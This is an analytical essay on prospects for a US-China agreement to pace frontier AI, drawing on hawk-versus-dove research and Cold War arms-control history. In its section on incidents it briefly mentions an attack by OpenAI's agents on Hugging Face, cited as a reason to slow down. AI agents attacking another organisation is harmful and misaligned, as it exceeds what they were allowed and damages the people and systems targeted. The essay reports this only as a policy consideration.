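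This episode does not show whether Beijing would refuse a slowdown, because Washington did not offer one. Trump had rejected the idea before Guo was asked about it. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common argument in the American AI industry that America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Thompson found that many people who make this argument begin by saying that they are not China experts. The September replies do little to support their claim that China won't slow down.

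### The July letter

An earlier open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", offers a partial comparison. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it on 28 July 2026, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase for his title six weeks later.

The letter does not appear to have provoked official Chinese criticism like September's. This fits the idea that the restrictions, or Amodei himself, caused the anger in September. But the letter's signatories were much less famous than Amodei, and they wrote before Coxon's resignation had put AI risk on the national news. The letter also came two months before a summit, while the September appeal came 12 days before one. Foreign ministry spokespeople mostly comment on what reporters ask, and reporters had more reason to ask about Amodei,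 so Beijing's apparent silence is not evidence that it welcomed the letter.

A better comparison would show Chinese AI researchers four versions of the appeal, with and without the chip restrictions and with and without Amodei's name. If adding his name alone made readers more hostile, his reputation would account for some of the hostility, though the experiment would still have to separate the effect of his hawkishness from that of his commercial interests.

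### The case for saying it anyway

There is a serious argument that Amodei was right to include the warning. If he believes a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, American officials need to hear it before they decide whether to slow down, because falling behind China is the biggest risk of his own proposal. He told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries kept going. Leaving this out of the essay to please Beijing would have misled American readers, and opponents in Washington would have raised the problem immediately.

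Amodei also argues that a lead gives a country room to slow down. If American companies are eight months ahead, they can spend up to eight months on extra safety work without being overtaken, even if China never agrees to anything. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, so eight months wouldn't be enough. If chip controls increased the lead to 18 months, the companies could take more than a year. On this reasoning, Xiang is wrong to call the position contradictory, because the restrictions make it possible for American companies to slow down even if negotiations fail.

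Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that any realistic lead would be long enough to make very advanced AI safe. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, thinks this will take many years and will probably require an agreement with China. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and return to competing only if negotiations fail. A pause would be a credible signal because a country that only wanted to win would be reluctant to give up months of progress. Amodei's offer to admit outside evaluators also requires a sacrifice from Anthropic, but it gives Beijing no evidence of what Washington would do with a larger lead.

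The main weakness in the argument for a lead is that an 18-month advantage would let the United States press on and dominate as easily as slow down. Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, argues that a large American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. If that is right, widening the lead to gain time could make the period more dangerous.

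An offer to loosen some chip controls in return for a verified slowdown would give Beijing a reason to want the slowdown and some evidence of what the American lead was for. But Amodei promised in November not to compromise on export controls. He may think the chips are too dangerous to trade for anything, which would be coherent, but that position leaves American negotiators with less to offer.

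The argument from honesty supports telling people that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, if that is true, and explaining why, but it doesn't require comparing chip sales to China with arming North Korea.

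## Who can reverse a hawkish position

In February 1972 President Richard Nixon went to Beijing and met Mao Zedong. The United States had refused to recognise the Communist government since 1949, and Nixon was known as a fierce anti-communist. The two countries didn't establish full diplomatic relations until 1979, but the visit eased tensions at once and was popular with American voters. It also produced the saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that voters accept conciliation from a hawk when they would suspect a dove of weakness. If this hawk's advantage is real, years of talk about beating China could make it easier for some politicians to sign an AI agreement.

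Nixon's visit is weak evidence for the saying "only Nixon could go to China." The American and Chinese governments both feared the Soviet Union, so they had reason to talk whoever was president. Nobody can know how voters would have reacted if Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat Nixon beat in 1968, had made the same trip.

### Why voters might trust a hawk who wants a deal

Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, explain the hawk's advantage with a model in which politicians know more than voters about how a policy will turn out, and voters don't know exactly what each politician wants. When a politician proposes a concession, voters can't tell whether circumstances call for it or the politician likes concessions. A liking for concessions is a less likely explanation if the politician is a hawk.

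Suppose voters think there is a 30% chance that a particular AI agreement would make the country safer. The other numbers here are also invented:

| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Would propose the agreement if it were good | 100% | 50% |
| Would propose the agreement if it were bad | 60% | 5% |
| Chance that the agreement is good, once proposed | 42% | 81% |

If voters want to be more than 50% sure that an agreement is good, they accept the hawk's proposals and reject the dove's. But the hawk proposes only half of the good agreements. If voters need to be only 40% sure, as they might for an emergency hotline, they accept the dove's proposals too. The country then gets twice as many good agreements from the dove as from the hawk, but also many more bad ones.

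An earlier version of the model, in *When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1995), implies something similar. Moderate policies tend to come from the party that favours them, and extreme ones from the party that normally opposes them. By that logic, a dove could set up an incident hotline, but a verified slowdown might need a hawk. The politician also has to make a real commitment, such as sending a bill to Congress, so Trump's remarks to reporters about shared AI safety standards would hardly count.

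The hawk's advantage also depends on what voters disagree about. *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter 1998) distinguishes disputes about information, where everyone could in principle agree on a policy, from disputes about values, where they can't. A hawk might convince voters that AI is more dangerous than they thought, or that inspectors could catch cheating, but someone who thinks it is wrong to sign anything with a dictatorship would learn nothing relevant from the hawk's change of mind.

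Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, models a government that faces a distrusted rival abroad and an opposition party at home that wants to replace it. When trust is low and continued conflict is damaging, the leader most likely to start cooperating is a moderate from the more hawkish party. Doves are better at getting the rival to cooperate in the short run, but cooperation is most likely to last if a hawk began it. Durability would matter a lot for an AI slowdown, which might have to survive several elections.

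### How large the advantage is at home

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the saying with survey experiments. In one, described in Mattes and Weeks (2018), 1,200 Americans read in April and May 2017 about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027. Some read that he was known as a hawk and others that he was known as a dove. In the scenario, relations with China were very tense, especially in the Arctic. Richards withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises there in half the versions and changed nothing in the rest.

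The friendly gesture increased disapproval of both the dove and the hawk, but the increase was 23 percentage points smaller for the hawk (12 points, compared with 35 for the dove).

Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, they punished both kinds of president, but doves more than hawks. If China responded in a friendly way, they still punished the dove but rewarded the hawk, the only case in the experiment where a president gained approval. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, as Cukierman and Tommasi's model predicts. They also tended to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

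But a reputation for hawkishness is different from a promise never to make a deal. If a president with both signed an AI agreement with Beijing, the reputation would make the policy look wiser, but the broken promise would make the president look inconsistent. The 16-point penalty Tomz found for an empty threat is not much smaller than the 23-point advantage, and the two experiments are too different to show which effect would matter more. A politician who wants to keep the option of an agreement would do better to sound tough in general than to rule out anything specific.

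Mattes and Weeks thought in 2018 that the advantage might help Trump, who had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" and was about to meet its leader, Kim Jong Un. Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz doubted this in a companion article. The meeting went ahead, but talks broke down in Hanoi the following February and North Korea kept its nuclear weapons. Trump could evidently meet Kim without too much political damage, but an agreement also required Kim's consent.

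### How the other side sees a hawk's offer

People in the rival country want to know whether the hawk's offer is sincere, and a history of hostile statements suggests that it may be a trick. They have less reason to ask whether the new policy is good for the hawk's voters.

The same two researchers tested this in 2021 and published the results in 2022. They asked Americans to imagine that a Russian leader, again in 2027, announced that he wanted to find common ground and closed some of Russia's Arctic bases. The researchers varied whether he was known for favouring military or diplomatic solutions, and whether he closed one base or all but two. Respondents then said whether the United States should close bases of its own, keep the same number or build more.

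In one experiment, 2,186 people read that the United States was stronger in the Arctic, with nine bases to Russia's seven. In the other, 2,389 people read that Russia was stronger, with nine bases to America's seven.

| Who was stronger at first | Bases Russia closed | Would close US bases in return | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
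| United States | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | 1 of 9 | 18% | under 3 points (not significant) |
| Russia | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

When the United States was stronger and Russia closed one base, about 30% of respondents would have reciprocated a hawk's gesture, compared with about 46% for a dove's. They were also 31 points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace than that the hawk did.

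The researchers expected a larger sacrifice to make up for a hawk's reputation. A larger sacrifice did increase support for reciprocating, but the dove's advantage shrank only from 16 points to 12, a change that could easily be due to chance. The 28-point gap in perceived sincerity also barely changed. These figures imply that a hawk who closed five of his seven bases won about 39% support, less than a dove who closed one.

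When Russia was stronger and closed one base, respondents again found the dove more sincere by 31 points, but this made no significant difference to whether they would reciprocate. Few people wanted to close American bases while Russia stayed ahead. When Russia closed seven of its nine bases, leaving the United States stronger, far more were willing to reciprocate.

This evidence about foreign reactions comes only from Americans judging a hypothetical Russian. The researchers expect people elsewhere, including in non-democracies, to be similarly sceptical of hawks, but they didn't test this. They found little sign that respondents who resembled political elites in traits such as age, education and political interest reacted differently from other respondents. But a Chinese official with intelligence reports and years of experience of American politics could react very differently from an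 American who has read a few paragraphs.

### Why a rival might still prefer a hawk

Some foreign leaders have preferred to deal with hawks. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, recounts that Mao told Nixon he "preferred rightists". Mao may only have been flattering Nixon, but a foreign leader has good reason to want a partner who can get an agreement accepted at home.

Goldfien finds clearer evidence in the peace between Egypt and Israel. Menachem Begin had opposed trading land for peace for years before he became Israel's prime minister in 1977. Egyptian president Anwar Sadat had complained in 1975 that Israel lacked a leader who could guide its public. According to Henry Kissinger, Sadat thought a strong Israeli leader would make peace and an affable one would not. Begin gave up the whole Sinai Peninsula. Many Israelis reasoned that if even he accepted this, there must be no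 alternative. Just before parliament voted on the deal, 75% of Israelis supported it.

Goldfien argues that the best pairing is a hawk who leads a democracy and a dove who leads an autocracy. A hawkish reputation helps a democratic leader convince voters. It gains an autocrat little at home, because he doesn't face voters and the powerful insiders who might remove him usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge a deal for themselves. A dovish reputation, however, helps him attract foreign partners. Goldfien applies this argument to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev.

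Two successful cases can't show how often such pairs succeed, and it isn't always clear who counts as a hawk. Cukierman and Tommasi count Sadat as one because he led a fairly effective war against Israel in 1973, but Goldfien calls him a dove because he had been seeking peace since 1970. Goldfien may also understate the danger to autocrats. Sadat ignored protests and the resignations of foreign ministers, but in 1981 he was assassinated by Islamist soldiers who were angry partly about the treaty.

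Goldfien's argument is compatible with the Arctic experiments, because a rival can care about both sincerity and the ability to deliver. Suppose Beijing thinks a hawkish president is 50% likely to be sincere and, if sincere, 90% likely to get an agreement through Congress. It thinks a dovish president is 80% likely to be sincere but only 50% likely to succeed. The hawk's offer has a 45% chance of producing an agreement, and the dove's has a 40% chance. If the agreement doesn't need a vote in Congress, the dove is the better partner, with an 80% chance against the hawk's 50%. A hotline probably wouldn't need a vote, while a slowdown would probably need new laws.

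Foreign rivals may also help a dove stay in power. Joe Clare argues in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* that rivals have a reason to concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, because a government led by that opposition would be harder to deal with. Hawkish rhetoric from an American opposition party could then improve the terms a dovish president gets from Beijing, though only if the president could get them approved.

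### What a leader can say or do to change course

The best-tested way to reverse a position is to cite new information. In Levy and colleagues' invasion experiment, approval of a president who backed out of a threat rose from 29% to 65% when respondents read that new information showed intervention was not in America's interest and that military experts agreed. Approval was lower, at 51%, for a president who had promised to stay out and did. In a follow-up survey, new intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the penalty for backing out on its own, with intelligence helping slightly more.

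The wording came from a 2012 study by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, which found a smaller effect. Levy and colleagues report that 39% of people in that study approved of a president who backed down after citing new information, while 33% approved of one who never got involved, a difference that could be due to chance. Both studies suggest that a good explanation can remove the penalty for backing down, but it is less clear whether voters will reward a leader for changing course.

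The explanation would be less powerful in practice than both experiments suggest. Respondents read as fact that the president had received the information, but a real president's opponents would call the explanation an excuse. Gooch (2022) notes that a persuasive justification can make up for the support politicians lose when they change position, and that timing also matters.

A leader can also redefine the goal. The appeal to America's interest that Evers and colleagues tested reduced the penalty for both Obama and Trump. That appeal is very general, so voters may not demand a detailed justification. The respondents in *Trade Rage* seem to have supported dropping a tariff threat because they didn't want to pay for the tariffs. A president could similarly start describing AI policy as a way to protect Americans from dangerous systems instead of a way to beat China.

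There is less evidence that claiming success works. Bessent did something like this when he credited America's lead for the talks. But few Americans in Pew's poll thought their country was ahead of China in AI, so most would find it hard to believe that it had won the race. President Richards did gain approval for a success, but only after China had responded well to his gesture, so a leader can't use that kind of success to justify making the gesture.

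A change of personnel can signal to a rival that a policy has changed. In July 1985 Gorbachev replaced Andrei Gromyko, who had been Soviet foreign minister since 1957, with Eduard Shevardnadze. According to Goldfien, Jack Matlock, the senior White House official for Soviet affairs, called this a "brilliant tactical move" that put Gorbachev in direct charge of foreign policy. Reagan noted the appointment in his diary the next day. The appointment suggested to both men that Gorbachev could carry out his promises.

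An election can also bring in a president who did not personally make the old promises. But waiting for a dove may not work. JOP Blog's *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation Differ* reports that when crises are likely, changes of leadership tend to bring in more hawkish leaders. Dovish leaders of democracies also often appoint hawks to protect themselves from political attacks at home. For this reason, an American president might send a well-known hawk to negotiate with Beijing, and Beijing might take the appointment as a bad sign.

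A large concession persuades a foreign audience more than words do. In the Arctic experiments, large gestures increased support for reciprocating by 8 points when the United States started stronger and by 26 points when it started weaker, but hawks still got a worse reception than doves. A hawkish president might therefore have to offer Beijing more than a dovish one would, perhaps by relaxing some chip controls or pausing some American AI development. However, voters at home are also likely to forgive a hawk for conceding more.

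### Which AI hawks could change course

A politician can be hawkish about an AI agreement in two ways, by distrusting China or by dismissing fears about AI. The most persuasive supporter of an agreement would have done both, as JD Vance did in his Paris speech. If he later said that AI had become so dangerous that Washington needed an agreement with Beijing, voters would have good reason to think something had changed. He would also have to reconcile the agreement with his pledge to close adversaries' pathways to AI capabilities, which would be easier if it didn't involve sharing technology.

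Dario Amodei is hawkish on China, which might reassure some voters, but he runs a company known for warning about AI, so few people would be surprised that he wants to slow down. He can't sign an agreement either, though his support might protect a president who did. Bernie Sanders has the opposite problem from Vance, because conservatives already suspect him of being too friendly to Chinese officials.

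Trump is harder to classify because he has often reversed himself, including on chip sales to China, so voters can infer less from any one reversal. His administration's agreement to set up an incident channel is only weak evidence for the hawk's advantage, because Joe Biden, who was less hawkish about AI, also reached agreements with China about it.

Republicans are the voters a hawk would most need to persuade. A survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 53% of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40% in 2024, including two-thirds of Democrats but only a third of Republicans. A president who already has majority support doesn't need a hawk's credibility to win it. But a formal treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, which in practice means votes from both parties.

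A dangerous incident could be the new information that lets a hawk change course, and it has an advantage over secret intelligence because voters can see it for themselves. But people could draw different lessons from it:

- If an American model caused the damage, politicians could conclude that they need stricter rules for American companies and no agreement with China.
- If a Chinese model caused it, hawks could call it an attack, or proof that Beijing is reckless.
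- If criminals used a powerful model against both countries, it would be easier to argue for cooperation.

In the experiments, the new information clearly favored one policy, and the experts agreed on it. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did not favor one policy so clearly. Amodei cited it as a reason to slow down, but Trump rejected a slowdown. An incident would probably give a president more help in reversing a hawkish position if experts had agreed beforehand which kinds of events would justify which responses.

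Even a hawk who convinced American voters might not convince Chinese officials. The Chinese public already distrusts the United States. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, describes a survey in which only 17% of Chinese respondents called the United States a friend to China. If Chinese officials react like the Americans in the Arctic experiments, they will see a sudden offer from someone like Vance as less sincere than the same offer from a dove.

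But Beijing may care more about being left behind than about whether an American offer is sincere. If China is behind in AI, it is in a similar position to the United States in the experiment where Russia had more bases. Most respondents in that experiment refused to reciprocate a small gesture that left their country behind, and the foreign leader's reputation made no significant difference. Beijing could reject a slowdown that preserved America's lead for the same reason, whoever proposed it.

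## Reversals and failures in Cold War arms control

John F. Kennedy, Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan each signed a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union after years in which American politicians had described it as a growing threat. Kennedy and Reagan had made some of the most famous of those statements, and the Senate approved their treaties. Carter's opponents accused him of softness, and the Senate never voted on his treaty. Events such as the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the rise of Mikhail Gorbachev may also explain these outcomes, so they are not clear support for the hawk's advantage that people associate with Nixon's trip to China.

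### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, many Americans concluded that it was also pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Kennedy used this fear in his 1960 presidential campaign. In October he said on television that the Soviets would be "ahead of us in those very decisive weapons of war", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

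There was no missile gap, and the United States never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union. In late 1957, US Air Force intelligence predicted that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by 1960, and the CIA predicted 100. The Soviets had deployed two by the end of 1960.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

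Day's *Of myths and missiles* disputes the common story that Kennedy was unaware of lower estimates of Soviet missile strength until he became president. According to a study that the Arms Control Association cites, officials had given him such estimates in open and closed hearings, but he preferred the Air Force's. In his defence, even the CIA was still predicting 36 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1960, and President Eisenhower could not publish his best evidence without revealing how he had collected it.

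Kennedy gave up his claim of a missile gap without much political damage. Soon after the inauguration, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he saw no gap. TIME's *The Missile Gap Flap* treated this as the new administration's first embarrassment, but Kennedy's Gallup approval rating stayed above 70% all year. In the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan says that by about March 1961 senior officials generally accepted that any gap was in America's favour. Kennedy later joked on a secret White House tape that he had been one of the patriotic and misguided people who spread the myth.

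The Kennedy administration found it harder to give up the missiles than the claim of a missile gap. According to Kaplan, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 2,000 Minuteman ICBMs, the Air Force's bomber and missile command wanted 10,000, and the White House wanted 600. McNamara chose 1,000. When Kennedy asked why, he replied that he couldn't get the Chiefs to accept fewer. Kennedy was still puzzled in December 1962. "I don't see quite why we're building as many as we're building," he said in a recording transcribed in the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget*.

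The missile gap is a better example of lasting damage from hawkish rhetoric than any broken promise in the survey experiments. Kennedy kept funding the missile build-up after he stopped believing in the gap. But the armed forces had wanted more missiles before he mentioned a gap, and they would have kept asking for them if he had said nothing. The historian Timothy Naftali, on the same panel, adds that officials feared a future Soviet programme that might leave America behind in four years. Some historians think the American build-up then spurred the Soviet one, while others think the Soviet Union would have built as many missiles anyway.

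### How Khrushchev took the correction

Khrushchev had no reason to resent Kennedy's claim, as a candidate, that the Soviet Union was winning. It bothered him much more when Kennedy's administration corrected that claim. According to Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, Kennedy worried that the Soviets and others might believe the United States was as weak as he had said. In October 1961 he therefore sent McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, to describe American nuclear strength in a public speech, which Kennedy edited line by line.

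Naftali argues that this speech destroyed Khrushchev's security strategy, which depended on the Americans not finding out how few missiles he had. Khrushchev told his colleagues that war was now possible. He put pressure on the United States around the world instead of avoiding confrontation while his missile programme caught up, and Naftali believes this led to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Kennedy brothers had a private channel to Khrushchev, but nobody in the administration seems to have suggested using it to tell him they knew he was bluffing.

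Khrushchev had other reasons to put missiles in Cuba, including to protect its government from another American-backed invasion. Even so, the episode suggests that accurate information can alarm a rival more than hawkish rhetoric does. Kennedy's false and alarmist campaign rhetoric suited Khrushchev, but Gilpatric's accurate figures frightened him because they exposed a weakness that Washington might exploit.

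### The speech of June 1963 and the test ban

American, British and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace the deadlock to inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. They first asked for 20 inspections a year, later lowered this to 8 to 10, and would privately have considered 5 or 6. The Soviets offered two or three, and at times none. The military weakness that Khrushchev had hidden by bluffing about missiles also helped block the test ban, because inspections could expose it. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

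On 10 June 1963, at American University in Washington, Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union. He said both countries had a deep interest in halting the arms race, and announced new test ban talks in Moscow. He also promised not to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere unless another country did.

The Soviet reaction to the speech was very favorable. The government newspaper *Izvestia* printed it in full, according to Murrow's *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency* (1963). On 26 July Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that it was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. Khrushchev had reason to be gracious because the negotiators had initialled a treaty the day before, but he had already praised the speech in public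 by 2 July, before the talks began.

Kennedy still criticised Moscow in the same speech, blaming the communist drive to impose its system on others for most of the world's tension. Khrushchev evidently could tolerate some hostile opinions as long as Kennedy gave some sign that he wanted an agreement.

It is less clear that the speech produced the treaty. Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had been exchanging secret messages and had arranged the Moscow talks before Kennedy announced them. The Cuban crisis had frightened both superpowers, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. On 2 July he dropped his demand that a partial ban come with a halt to underground testing. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1963) attributed this partly to his wish to keep a door open to the West in case the quarrel got worse.

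The partial ban also removed the inspection problem because it allowed underground tests, so nobody had to distinguish them from earthquakes. The Joint Chiefs made this point in the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). Washington had suggested such a ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so Khrushchev was accepting an old offer. The speech may have made it easier for him to accept that summer, and Burr and Montford credit it, along with the secret messages, with easing tensions.

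At home, one Ohio newspaper called the speech an "appeasement cue", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. The Joint Chiefs were a bigger danger to Kennedy because their opposition would have doomed a treaty in the Senate. In April they had argued that America needed to test weapons in every environment to achieve or maintain superiority. They supported this treaty after the White House promised continued underground testing and better monitoring. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

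By then the public no longer believed in the missile gap, which helped Kennedy. In the Senate debate, recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), one speaker noted that every committee witness but one thought the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons. Senators would probably have been far more reluctant to restrict testing if they had thought the country was behind. In a speech also called *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy described the agreement as partly the result of Western resolve in Berlin and Cuba.

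The treaty reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because both countries moved their tests underground. The military could accept the treaty because testing could continue.

### SALT II and the Committee on the Present Danger

In June 1979, Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty negotiated in the second round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II). The treaty set equal limits on the two countries' long-range missile launchers and bombers. Carter needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it, and by then a well-organised campaign had been attacking his arms control policy for more than two years.

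The leading group was the Committee on the Present Danger, which former officials and other prominent hawks from both parties had set up in 1976. It warned that the Soviet Union was seeking dominance through an unprecedented military build-up. Its most formidable member was Paul Nitze, a former senior defence official who had helped negotiate the first SALT agreements. Carter had passed him over for a job, and according to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, spite was part of his motive, though he had held similar views for decades.

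In the title's scenario, the Soviets destroy most of America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack but spare its cities. The president could still use submarines and bombers to destroy Soviet cities, but the Soviets would then destroy American ones, so the president surrenders. Nitze thought such an attack unlikely, but he worried that Soviet leaders, knowing how it would end, would take more risks elsewhere. In his view, SALT II left them with the large missiles that made the attack possible and would lull Congress into not funding a response.

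Many experts found Nitze's scenarios far-fetched. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, called them "highly implausible", although he agreed that the land-based missiles were becoming vulnerable. But nobody could prove what would happen in a nuclear war, and senators weren't allowed to see the war plans. Nitze had kept his security clearances and spoke with great authority. He made a detailed argument that a particular kind of agreement would make the country less safe, which is very different from a slogan about winning a race.

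The campaign had an early success in 1977, before Carter had negotiated anything. When Carter nominated Paul Warnke as his chief negotiator, Nitze attacked Warnke, a former friend, in Senate testimony. The Senate confirmed Warnke by 58 votes to 40, but Platt (1982), in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, points out that the 40 were six more than opponents would need to block a treaty. That August, Carter met Nitze and other members of the committee and wrote in his diary that they had insinuated "that we were on the verge of catastrophe".

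Other people's warnings had made any agreement politically riskier for Carter before he signed one, even though he had made no hawkish promise that signing would break.

### Rhetoric or Soviet behaviour

Public support for the treaty collapsed in 1979. Platt gives these results from NBC News and the Associated Press, who asked Americans whether they favoured the new agreement:

| 1979 | In favour | Opposed | Not sure |
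|---|---|---|---|
| April | 72% | 19% | 8% |
| July | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| September | 43% | 50% | 7% |

The Soviet Union didn't invade Afghanistan until that December, so the invasion can't explain the decline. The timing better fits the explanation that the treaty's critics caused it, because the terms were final by June and the Senate hearings gave opponents a large audience over the summer.

In March 1979, Gallup found that 27% of the public were informed about the treaty and supported it, while 9% were informed and opposed it. A year later, the share who were informed and supportive had barely changed, at 26%, but the share who were informed and opposed had nearly tripled, also to 26%. Some people may have switched sides in both directions, but this is what one would expect if most of those who learned about the treaty that year learned about it from its opponents.

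Soviet conduct made those opponents' warnings about Soviet ambitions much more convincing. The Soviet Union had been increasing its military spending for years, and it had joined Cuban troops in backing Ethiopia in its war with Somalia over the Ogaden region. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, said that SALT was "buried in the sands of Ogaden". In September 1979 a row broke out over a Soviet brigade in Cuba.

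Platt thinks both explanations leave out Carter's political mistakes. The administration presented SALT II as a modest step towards a better treaty, which drew attention to SALT II's shortcomings. It kept senior Pentagon officials from defending the treaty publicly until it was signed, while opponents ran a multi-million-dollar campaign. Senator John Glenn, who cared mainly about detecting Soviet cheating, asked for a simple table showing how well the United States could monitor each weapon, and waited about eight months for it. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, offered to act as an honest broker, but the administration declined. Carter had already campaigned for Baker's opponent in 1978.

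The delays also hurt the treaty's chances in the Senate. The two governments had nearly reached agreement in the autumn of 1977, and Brzezinski later speculated that the Senate would "probably" have approved the treaty if they had finished it 8 to 12 months sooner. The hawks would have made much the same arguments then, but they would have had less time to spread them and fewer Soviet actions to cite.

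On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate on the treaty, citing the invasion of Afghanistan (White House, 1980). The treaty was probably in serious trouble already. *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (New York Times, 1980) reported the next day that some people took the request as an admission that the treaty had little chance. Rowny, a general who had represented the Joint Chiefs at the talks and opposed the result, recalled that it had about 55 votes, well short of two-thirds, and had been "dead in the water for several months". Nineteen senators had also signed a letter setting out serious concerns, according to the State Department's history of the negotiations. Carter might have won some of them over by spending more on defence, but the invasion made that irrelevant.

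The stalled treaty may also have made Moscow less cautious about invading Afghanistan. According to the National Security Archive, the chief aide to Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko later said that Gromyko had given up on relations with the United States by early December 1979. He would then have had less reason to protect them. But events in Kabul mattered more to Brezhnev, whose turning point was the murder of the Afghan leader, Nur Muhammad Taraki, in October. Nitze thought Soviet nuclear strength had made Moscow bold. According to his biography, a more convincing explanation is that Brezhnev feared a US-friendly government on his border and thought détente was dead anyway.

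Reagan, himself a member of the Committee on the Present Danger, said in 1980 that SALT II should be scrapped, and in a Harris poll after the election 64% of Americans agreed with him. But as president he kept to its terms, and both governments did so until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022). The hawks' campaign had helped to prevent the treaty's ratification, but Reagan, one of those hawks, found its limits useful enough to keep.

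Americans had not turned against arms control. In late 1980, 83% told pollsters that it was vital to reach an agreement with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear arms. But a growing share also wanted military superiority and higher defence spending. A president who offered both arms control and military strength would have had an easier time than Carter.

### The "evil empire"

On 8 March 1983 Reagan asked an audience of evangelical Christians in Florida to oppose a nuclear freeze, a popular proposal for both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons. He told them not to ignore "the aggressive impulses of an evil empire". Two months later the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution anyway.

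The phrase "evil empire" described the Soviet Union's character and committed Reagan to nothing. In the same speech, he said that Americans should still seek an understanding with Moscow, and he repeated his "zero option" proposal of November 1981 to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union was deploying SS-20s, medium-range missiles that could hit Western Europe, and NATO planned to respond with American cruise missiles and Pershing IIs. Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if Moscow scrapped its own. The treaty he signed in 1987 was very close to that offer, so he could defend it without contradicting anything he had proposed in the speech.

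TASS, the official Soviet news agency, said the speech showed that the administration could think only in terms of confrontation. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote in his memoir *In Confidence* (1995) that Reagan's hard line strengthened the people in Moscow who wanted an equally hard line. Yet some small-scale cooperation survived. That summer the Soviet government let a group of Pentecostal Christians emigrate, as Reagan had privately asked, and the two countries agreed on a new grain deal.

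Relations became much worse in the autumn. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. On 28 September the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said that recent events had dispelled any illusions that the Reagan administration might change for the better. In November the first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles.

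Earlier that month NATO had held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its officers rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how close the exercise came to causing disaster. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and concluded that the United States might inadvertently have placed relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". But US intelligence agencies had judged in May 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. Simon Miles came to a similar conclusion from Soviet and East European records in "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020).

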